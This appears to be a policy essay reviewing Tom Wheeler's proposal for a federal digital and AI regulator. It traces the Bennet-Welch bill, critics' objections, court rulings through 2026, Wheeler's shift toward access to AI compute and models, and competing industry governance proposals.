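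Wheeler and colleagues dealt with this in 2020 by letting the agency bypass the committee. Under *Appendix 3* (2020) of their paper, a Code Council, half from industry and half from the public, would have up to six months to study an issue and recommend a standard. The public would then have up to three months to comment before the agency adopted, amended or rejected it. The agency could instead skip the council and write the rule itself, which would normally take at least six months. The agency could also fine violators, and people harmed by a violation could sue. The duty to deal, one of the two duties from Wheeler's lecture, would apply only to platforms that the agency judged "systemically important".

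This timetable is quick for Washington but less so compared with the pace of AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 only four months after ChatGPT, and the timetable sets no deadline for the agency's own review.

Wheeler's proposal to let the regulator act alone comes partly from his own experience. He had helped set up a voluntary consumer code for the wireless industry, and found that the need for consensus gave every company a veto. Later, as a regulator, he asked the industry to add a provision on unlocking phones that customers had paid off. The major companies complied, then complained that others had not. The electricity industry is a better precedent. Its reliability organization, NERC, relied on voluntary policies until the 2003 blackout in the Northeast, after which Congress provided for mandatory standards under federal supervision.

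Senators Michael Bennet of Colorado and Peter Welch of Vermont, both Democrats, put much of this design into the Digital Platform Commission Act. Bennet introduced the first version in 2022, and at the book launch he called Wheeler the "progenitor" of the idea. According to a summary by the Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2024), the commission would have five members and could investigate companies, make rules and impose fines. It could also require systemically important platforms to submit to audits and explain their algorithms.

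The bill also has a Code Council, but industry gets a smaller share of the seats. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet describes 18 members: six from digital platforms, six from public interest groups, universities and other "financially disinterested" backgrounds, and six technical experts. The council's recommendations become binding only if the commission approves them. The 2023 version of the bill deals more directly with AI. According to Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), it covers algorithm-generated content and requires certain platforms to publicly assess the risks of their algorithms. Axios' *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023) reported that the bill also requires a design code to protect children and standards for age verification.

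A hypothetical case, not one of Wheeler's, shows how the steps would fit together. A company sells an app that copies voices for audiobooks, and scammers use it to imitate people's grandchildren. The scam is already illegal, but selling the app may not be. The agency publishes a report on the losses and gives a group of app makers, banks, consumer advocates and researchers six months to propose a standard. The group proposes that no service may copy a living person's voice without that person's consent, and it sets a maximum failure rate in testing. The app makers have slipped in an exemption for free accounts, and the agency removes it.

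Each company then chooses its own method. One has the speaker read a random sentence aloud, while another offers only the voices of actors it has hired. Agency staff test the apps by trying to copy strangers' voices, and fine the companies whose apps allow it. A year later scammers learn to fake the random sentence, the advisory group reports it, and the standard goes back for revision. The process works fairly well here, mainly because testers can check for consent. It would do little to stop a scammer who runs a downloaded model at home.

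### Standards instead of licenses

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and enforce safety standards. Wheeler calls this two-thirds of the right idea because he wants the agency and the standards but not the licensing.

Wheeler's objection to licensing AI comes from his experience at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. A license keeps competitors out, and its holders gain money and then political influence. Broadcasters were supposed to provide diverse voices and fairness in return for their licenses, but over the years the industry got those obligations weakened or removed. Licensing also doesn't stop people who operate without a license. Wheeler's FCC once shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter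 in a Brooklyn attic, and he expects people to create "pirate AI" from models that anyone can download and alter.

The argument that licenses shut out competitors is weaker for AI than for radio. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so a broadcast license has to exclude somebody. An AI license could go to every company that passed the test, though the cost of passing would still favor large ones. Toy makers also had to meet FCC standards for products like Elmo, and they did not become a cartel. Pirate AI is as much of a problem for Wheeler's standards as for Altman's licenses, because the agency would have to find the pirate in either case.

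Licensing also lets the government examine a system before anyone uses it, an advantage Wheeler doesn't discuss. A standard based on effects works best once the effects are known. Waiting to see the effects may be acceptable for a misleading chatbot, but it's a poor way to discover that a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

Wheeler returned to standards in *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), written with Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff. They add two elements to the supervised process: market rewards for companies that exceed the minimum, and continuing checks on compliance. They also address the risk that competitors who meet to write rules will break antitrust law. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department announced that sharing technical information about cyberthreats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Wheeler and Levin want similar clearance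 for work on AI safety, provided that companies don't discuss prices or business plans.

### Objections to a new agency

In 2023, Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed their own commission, which would require the largest technology companies to hold licenses that it could revoke. Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* called their bill the first to take that approach. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, argued in response that no such commission is needed.

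Wheeler concedes part of this when he says that existing law covers fraud and discrimination. For the rest, he argues in the April 2023 essay that separate agencies each overseeing their own sector do not amount to a national policy. That is true, but it doesn't explain why Congress shouldn't simply give the FTC more power and money. Wheeler and colleagues reply that Congress has for years held down the FTC's budget and jurisdiction when the FTC tried to be proactive, but Congress would also set the new agency's budget.

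On the podcast, Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who had questioned Wheeler's history of regulation, made the more basic objection that AI is a general-purpose technology, like the computer, and the government has no department of computers. Wheeler answered that road safety regulators would still handle AI in cars, and the Food and Drug Administration would handle it in medical devices. The new agency would lend them experts and concentrate on broader issues. This is reasonable, but it means the agency would mainly regulate platforms and the companies that make general AI models, a much smaller role than the book's rhetoric suggests.

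The regulator might struggle to hire those experts, since machine learning engineers were earning millions of dollars, as Rozenshtein pointed out. Wheeler said the government had to try and should make a special effort to pay them, and he noted that a public program had sequenced the human genome. But the genome project had a fixed goal and scientists could build careers on it, whereas a regulator needs people who will keep up with an industry that is always trying to hire them away. At the launch, Bennet hoped the mission would attract some of them and said the bill's panel of industry experts would help fill the gap.

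That solution makes capture more likely. An agency that relies on companies for its knowledge may come to see problems as they do, and Rozenshtein worried that regulation would entrench OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Wheeler's reply was mostly about hypocrisy. He said that large companies plead for small competitors they spend every day trying to destroy, and that executives who had complained to him about rigid rules complained of "regulatory uncertainty" when he offered flexible ones. He is probably right about the executives, but Rozenshtein was not speaking for them, so this doesn't answer his concern.

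The agency's design is a better answer to the concern about capture. The council's public members, the agency's power to overrule the council and private people's right to sue would all make capture harder, though not impossible. Wheeler and colleagues cite FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, as a model, but also report that government auditors found official supervision of FINRA uneven. The summary of the Bennet-Welch bill requires the council's public members to be financially disinterested, but not its technical experts, who could hold the deciding votes. Some conservatives worry instead about capture by politicians. TheBlaze's *Democrats seek to create new federal agency that would regulate speech* objected that the council would include experts on disinformation, who might suppress opinions the government dislikes.

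The courts could also be an obstacle, because under the major questions doctrine the Supreme Court expects Congress to give clear permission before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. Wheeler (2023) discussed the doctrine in *Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation*, a month before the book came out. It makes the Harvard paper's advice to keep companies' obligations as general and flexible as possible harder to follow, since a vaguer statute makes it easier for a company to argue that Congress never approved a particular rule.

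Michael Nelson of the Carnegie Endowment, who had worked on telecommunications law in the Clinton White House, raised the bluntest objection from the audience at the launch. He liked the proposal but gave it one chance in a thousand of succeeding. He recalled a short draft from 1994 that grew over two years into a "monster bill" because each part of the industry added language to hold back the others. Welch agreed that money in politics threatened the whole effort. Bennet pointed out that Congress had recently passed a major climate law despite the same kind of money, though its passage came down to one senator from West Virginia.

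## Reviews of the book and the test of events, 2023 to 2026

Kirkus Reviews had raised a similar doubt before Michael Nelson questioned whether Congress would ever create the agency. It called the book "a rock-solid plan for controlling the tech giants" but thought policymakers were unlikely to find the courage to act on it. The reviewer pointed out that public distrust of the companies might never become organized pressure for regulation, that the companies had invested billions in political protection, and that neither party had a Theodore Roosevelt.

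Two other trade reviews were favorable, with smaller reservations. Publishers Weekly found Wheeler persuasive on why technology executives won't regulate themselves, but considered his recommendations "somewhat unspecific". Library Journal called his solutions "complicated but feasible". The 2020 Harvard paper contains much of the detail that Publishers Weekly found lacking, such as the Code Council and its deadlines.

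All three are short prepublication notices, which mainly help libraries and bookshops decide what to order, and none examines Wheeler's history or the design of the agency he proposes. Scholarly reviews are scarce. *Annotated Bibliography* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) lists more than 20 proposals for a digital regulator, including the Harvard paper but not the book.

The publisher's page lists three endorsements under the heading "Reviews": from the filmmaker Ken Burns, from Kathleen Hall Jamieson of the University of Pennsylvania, where Wheeler gave his 2018 lecture, and from Senator Bennet. Bennet praised Wheeler's "compelling case to stand up a new federal body", which Bennet's own bill would create. Wheeler had endorsed that bill in a 2022 press release, quoted in *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate* (Hendrix, 2022). Both men may be sincere, but neither is an independent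 judge of the other's proposal.

A later version of the publisher's text adds that on November 3, 2023, Barack Obama, who had appointed Wheeler chairman of the FCC, put the book on a list of his reading about the rise of AI. The choice is slightly odd, since AI takes up half of one chapter in the book's contents list.

Brookings published a similar book the same year, Mark MacCarthy's *Regulating Digital Industries*, which also proposes a single agency for competition, privacy and speech. According to Just Security's *An Optimist's Guide to Reining In Big Tech*, MacCarthy concedes that this is a "Herculean ask" and offers a fallback, a new technology bureau inside the FTC that could later become a separate agency. Unlike Wheeler, he didn't want the new regulator to oversee companies that design AI systems.

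### What Congress did

Kirkus has been right about Congress so far. The Senate sent the 2023 Bennet-Welch bill to its Commerce Committee the day the senators introduced it, and Congress Docket's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) records no later action. In January 2024 Bennet and Welch joined Graham and Warren, who had a competing bill, in a letter to Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer. Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Sen. Welch Joins Sens. Bennet, Graham and Warren in Urging Congressional Leadership* (2024) describes it as a call for a new independent agency. Graham's signature showed that at least one prominent Republican accepted the basic idea, but the letter didn't produce a law.

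Keith (2026) reports in *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create 'Digital FCC'* that Bennet and Welch introduced the bill again in September 2026. The Republican-controlled Congress had little more than three months left, and any bill it doesn't pass will lapse in January 2027. Other members have had no more success. Lenhart and Ramzanali list four bills to create a new agency for privacy or digital platforms, the oldest from 2019. Counting the September bill, members have now introduced these proposals eleven times.

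The idea of a specialized agency has more support among specialists than it had in 2023. In February 2026 Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff who has written with Wheeler, told a Washington conference that the government was deliberately "dumb and stupid when it comes to AI" and that "you actually need another agency". Chris Lewis, who runs the advocacy group Public Knowledge, and the other panelists agreed that such an agency would protect consumers better than the FCC or FTC could, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026).

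Later that month George Washington University and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator held a day-long summit on a "new digital regulator". The organizers' page, the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *Designing a New Digital Regulator* (2026), says that many of the people who had written the earlier proposals attended, including Gene Kimmelman, one of Wheeler's two co-authors on the Harvard paper. Wheeler isn't on the list of participants, though some people asked the organizers not to name them.

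In *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*, which came out of the summit, Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) ask whether a commission or a single director should run the agency, how its design could prevent capture, which industries it should cover and whether it should license companies. Critics had put the same questions to Wheeler. Lenhart and Ramzanali also ask about funding, a question that is more promising for him. If the agency were funded by industry fees, as the Food and Drug Administration partly is, Congress could not weaken it so easily through the annual budget, which is how Wheeler says Congress weakened the FTC. But fees also make a regulator depend on the companies that pay them.

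Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997, is much more confident about legislation than Kirkus was. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act*, Hundt (2026) considers it nearly certain that Congress will pass a law on AI companies, though probably not before 2027. His main reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic want one, because they are investing tens of billions of dollars and cannot plan around ad hoc government decisions. The cable and cellular companies that Wheeler once represented wanted federal law for much the same reason, so Hundt's prediction is plausible. His reasoning also suggests that any law would suit the largest companies.

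### What the courts did

While Congress waited, the courts made the kind of agency Wheeler wants harder to build. The first setback was to his best-known rules, on net neutrality. The FCC voted three to two to restore them in April 2024, according to TV Technology's *U.S. Appeals Court Strikes Down FCC's Net Neutrality Rules*. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the new order that July, ten days before most of it would have taken effect. On January 2, 2025, three judges unanimously set aside the whole order, according to the law firm DWT's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025).

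The reason was the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of June 2024. For 40 years, the *Chevron* doctrine had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The judges who upheld Wheeler's own order in 2016 deferred to the FCC under that doctrine. *Loper Bright* ended it, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the Communications Act for itself and decided that broadband companies offer only an "information service". Without a new law, the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025).

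The ruling matters for the book's proposal as well as for Wheeler's record, because he wants an expert agency to fill in the details of a general law. Judges will now decide for themselves what the general terms in such a law mean. Congress can still give an agency discretion if it says so clearly, but that would take much more careful drafting than a phrase like "duty of care" suggests.

The second setback came on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled for President Trump, who had fired FTC member Rebecca Kelly Slaughter in March 2025 without giving the cause the law required. The six-to-three decision overturned a 91-year-old precedent, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the president must control the FTC because it exercises executive power, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme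 Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, holding the same day that the administration had not given a Fed official whom Trump fired for cause a chance to argue her case, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026).

The president could now remove members of a five-member commission like the one in the Bennet-Welch bill at will. Hundt thinks the greater loss is bipartisanship. Commissioners from the minority party had many ways to make things difficult for a chairman, so chairmen usually looked for agreement, and Hundt says almost all of his FCC's decisions were unanimous. If a president can remove the minority commissioners, the chairman no longer needs their agreement.

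Wheeler's record suggests that Hundt is describing the easier cases. The FCC adopted, repealed and restored net neutrality by the same three-to-two margin, and minority commissioners did little to moderate any of those decisions. Rules for Google or OpenAI would probably be just as contentious, and a purely partisan commission would make them even easier to reverse after an election.

According to his Brookings profile, Wheeler wrote in *Newsweek* in April 2025 that the FCC, his old agency, was attacking the principles of the First Amendment in the amendment's name, and in *The Guardian* that July about the Trump administration's "weaponization" of the agency. His warnings are an argument against his own proposal for a digital regulator. A president who can turn a broadcasting regulator against television stations could turn a digital regulator against social media companies, especially if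 that regulator were responsible for "truth and trust". Congress could forbid the new agency to take any action on speech, but it would then have to drop much of the book's program on truth and trust.

None of this has changed Wheeler's mind about the need for regulation. In a November 2026 interview, when he was 80, he told McCarthy (2026, *Ex-US media regulator Tom Wheeler*) that Americans "have a lot to learn from the EU".

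### From platforms to AI infrastructure

In the three years after the book came out, Wheeler's attention moved from the personal data that platforms hoard to the machines and models behind AI. At a Brookings panel in December 2025, he said that three companies owned "two-thirds of all the cloud compute capacity in the United States", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). The article's subheading changes this to two-thirds of "AI compute", which is a different quantity because cloud computers, which companies rent out over the internet, also run ordinary websites, payrolls and databases.

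Five weeks later, at a Brussels event for the tenth anniversary of the European Union's net neutrality rules, he gave roughly the same share for the whole world. In *Tenth Anniversary of EU Open Internet Regulation*, Wheeler (2026) identifies data, computing power and models as the three bottlenecks of the AI economy. He wants to move from an open internet to "open intelligence", in which companies building AI applications get access to all three without discrimination. In Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence*, an essay version of the speech, he calls computing power a "strategic moat". Its owners can protect their position with bundled services, long contracts and prices that outsiders can't compare.

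Wheeler cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech finding that closed AI models, whose owners don't let others download them, have about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. Open models are cheaper and often perform comparably, so he attributes the gap to lock-in, where developers build their software around one company's interface and then find it costly to switch. Lock-in is a reasonable explanation for part of the gap, but some customers probably pay more because the closed model does their particular job better, and usage figures can't distinguish between these two reasons.

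In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), Wheeler draws on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which tried to create competition by making telephone companies open their networks to competitors. He proposes that an expert agency first guarantee fair access to computing power, models and distribution, then deal with AI's effects through safety tests, audits, civil rights protections and antitrust cases. He argues that access must come first because nobody can audit a system without it.

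That argument mixes up two kinds of access. A safety inspector needs to examine a model, and a startup needs to buy the model's services at a fair price, but the government could require either kind of access without the other. The 1996 law is also a discouraging precedent. The FCC carried out more than 100 rulemakings and other actions under it, yet by Wheeler's own account "scale won": AT&T largely reassembled itself, broadcasting became more concentrated, and local cable companies merged into a few national ones.

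Wheeler next criticized the Trump administration. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework of AI recommendations for Congress, on subjects such as child safety and American leadership. In *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), published by Brookings, Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argue that the framework lists AI's effects but leaves out the people whose decisions cause them. They again call for an expert federal agency, and they announce a book of their own, *Power & Peril*. They also say that the concentration of decisions in a few hands is a more immediate risk than machines escaping human control. By September, Wheeler was evidently giving safety more attention, as he had taken part in a Brookings podcast about existential risk and published *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

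The most specific proposal came in May. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models to thousands of application companies while also competing with them. Customers paid more than $37 billion for this access in 2025, three times as much as the year before. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a popular coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to keep selling Claude to a company that a competitor was about to buy. Ramzanali and Wheeler would forbid model providers to cut off customers in this way, to give competitors worse prices or slower service, or to use data from competitors' accounts to copy their products.

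The Windsurf case is a good example of the problem and resembles the conduct that net neutrality was meant to prevent. The list of dominant companies, however, fits poorly with Wheeler's earlier claim in Brussels that the old platform companies were using their power to lead in AI. Of the three leading model providers he named in May, only Google was one of the five companies that the book mainly criticizes. OpenAI and Anthropic are newcomers, though they depend on older companies for computing power. Wheeler's February essay also says that models are starting to become a commodity with shrinking profits, which is hard to reconcile with his description of them a month earlier as the final bottleneck.

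Others also disagree about how competitive the industry is. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expects commercial AI to become less competitive because established companies control computing infrastructure, data, models and distribution. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, calls the market for AI chips highly competitive and points to the chips that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are designing for themselves. Those chips are good evidence that Nvidia faces competition, but the three companies designing them are also the large cloud companies. Success in chips would give them control of one more layer of the system that worries Wheeler.

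### Can anyone share a data center?

Wheeler's turn to computing power creates a problem for one of the book's central ideas, that digital assets differ from industrial ones because copying them costs almost nothing and many people can use them at once. A chip in a data center is much more like his ton of coal, because it is expensive, wears out, and can't train one company's model while it is training another's. In Brussels Wheeler cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the world will spend $5.2 trillion on new AI data centers by 2030. A finished model is still a file that its owner can copy cheaply, but every answer it produces uses chips and electricity.

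This weakens the case for treating the AI economy as something other than industry, and it complicates the remedy. If Google's engineers and a startup both want the same 10,000 chips next month, the regulator would have to decide who goes first. It would also have to decide what price is fair, because Google could charge everyone a price that hurts only outsiders, since its own payments stay in the company.

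The old railroad and telephone commissions spent decades on decisions like these, and Wheeler wanted to abandon their methods. He says that his access rule "is not micromanagement". Yet in his essay on the 1996 law, he recalls that the FCC had to judge whether the fees for connecting to a competitor's network were "just and reasonable". An agency that guarantees access to scarce chips could hardly avoid making similar judgments.

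### Who writes the rules for AI in late 2026

The United States still has no general federal law on AI. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the Trump administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for the most capable models in August 2026 but declined to publish it. States have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act took effect in 2026 and impose transparency and safety duties on developers of the most capable models (Hoover Institution, 2026). Trump had tried to discourage such laws with an executive order in December 2025.

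Some companies now propose arrangements much like Wheeler's. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, sets out Google's plan for an independent organization, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, that would write safety standards for the most advanced models. The main difference is that Google's audits would be voluntary, while Wheeler's agency could impose fines.

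OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested in November that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). Such limits could be sensible, but if the companies set them among themselves, they would be making rules for the public in the way the book criticizes. They might also need protection from antitrust law. An agreement to hold back products goes well beyond the sharing of safety information for which Wheeler and Levin requested clearance in 2024.

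Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants Congress to write the rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. His proposal is closer to the book's demand for public authority. But it goes further than Wheeler, who rejected licensing, because it would let the government stop a model before anyone had used it.

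David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Kolko made a similar accusation about the railroads and the law of 1887, and Sacks's should be tested in the same way, by asking who would pay for the rules and who could escape them. Mandatory testing would cost Anthropic money too, but a smaller competitor would find it harder to afford. But a power to block training would mainly affect the few companies that can afford to train the largest models, including Anthropic.
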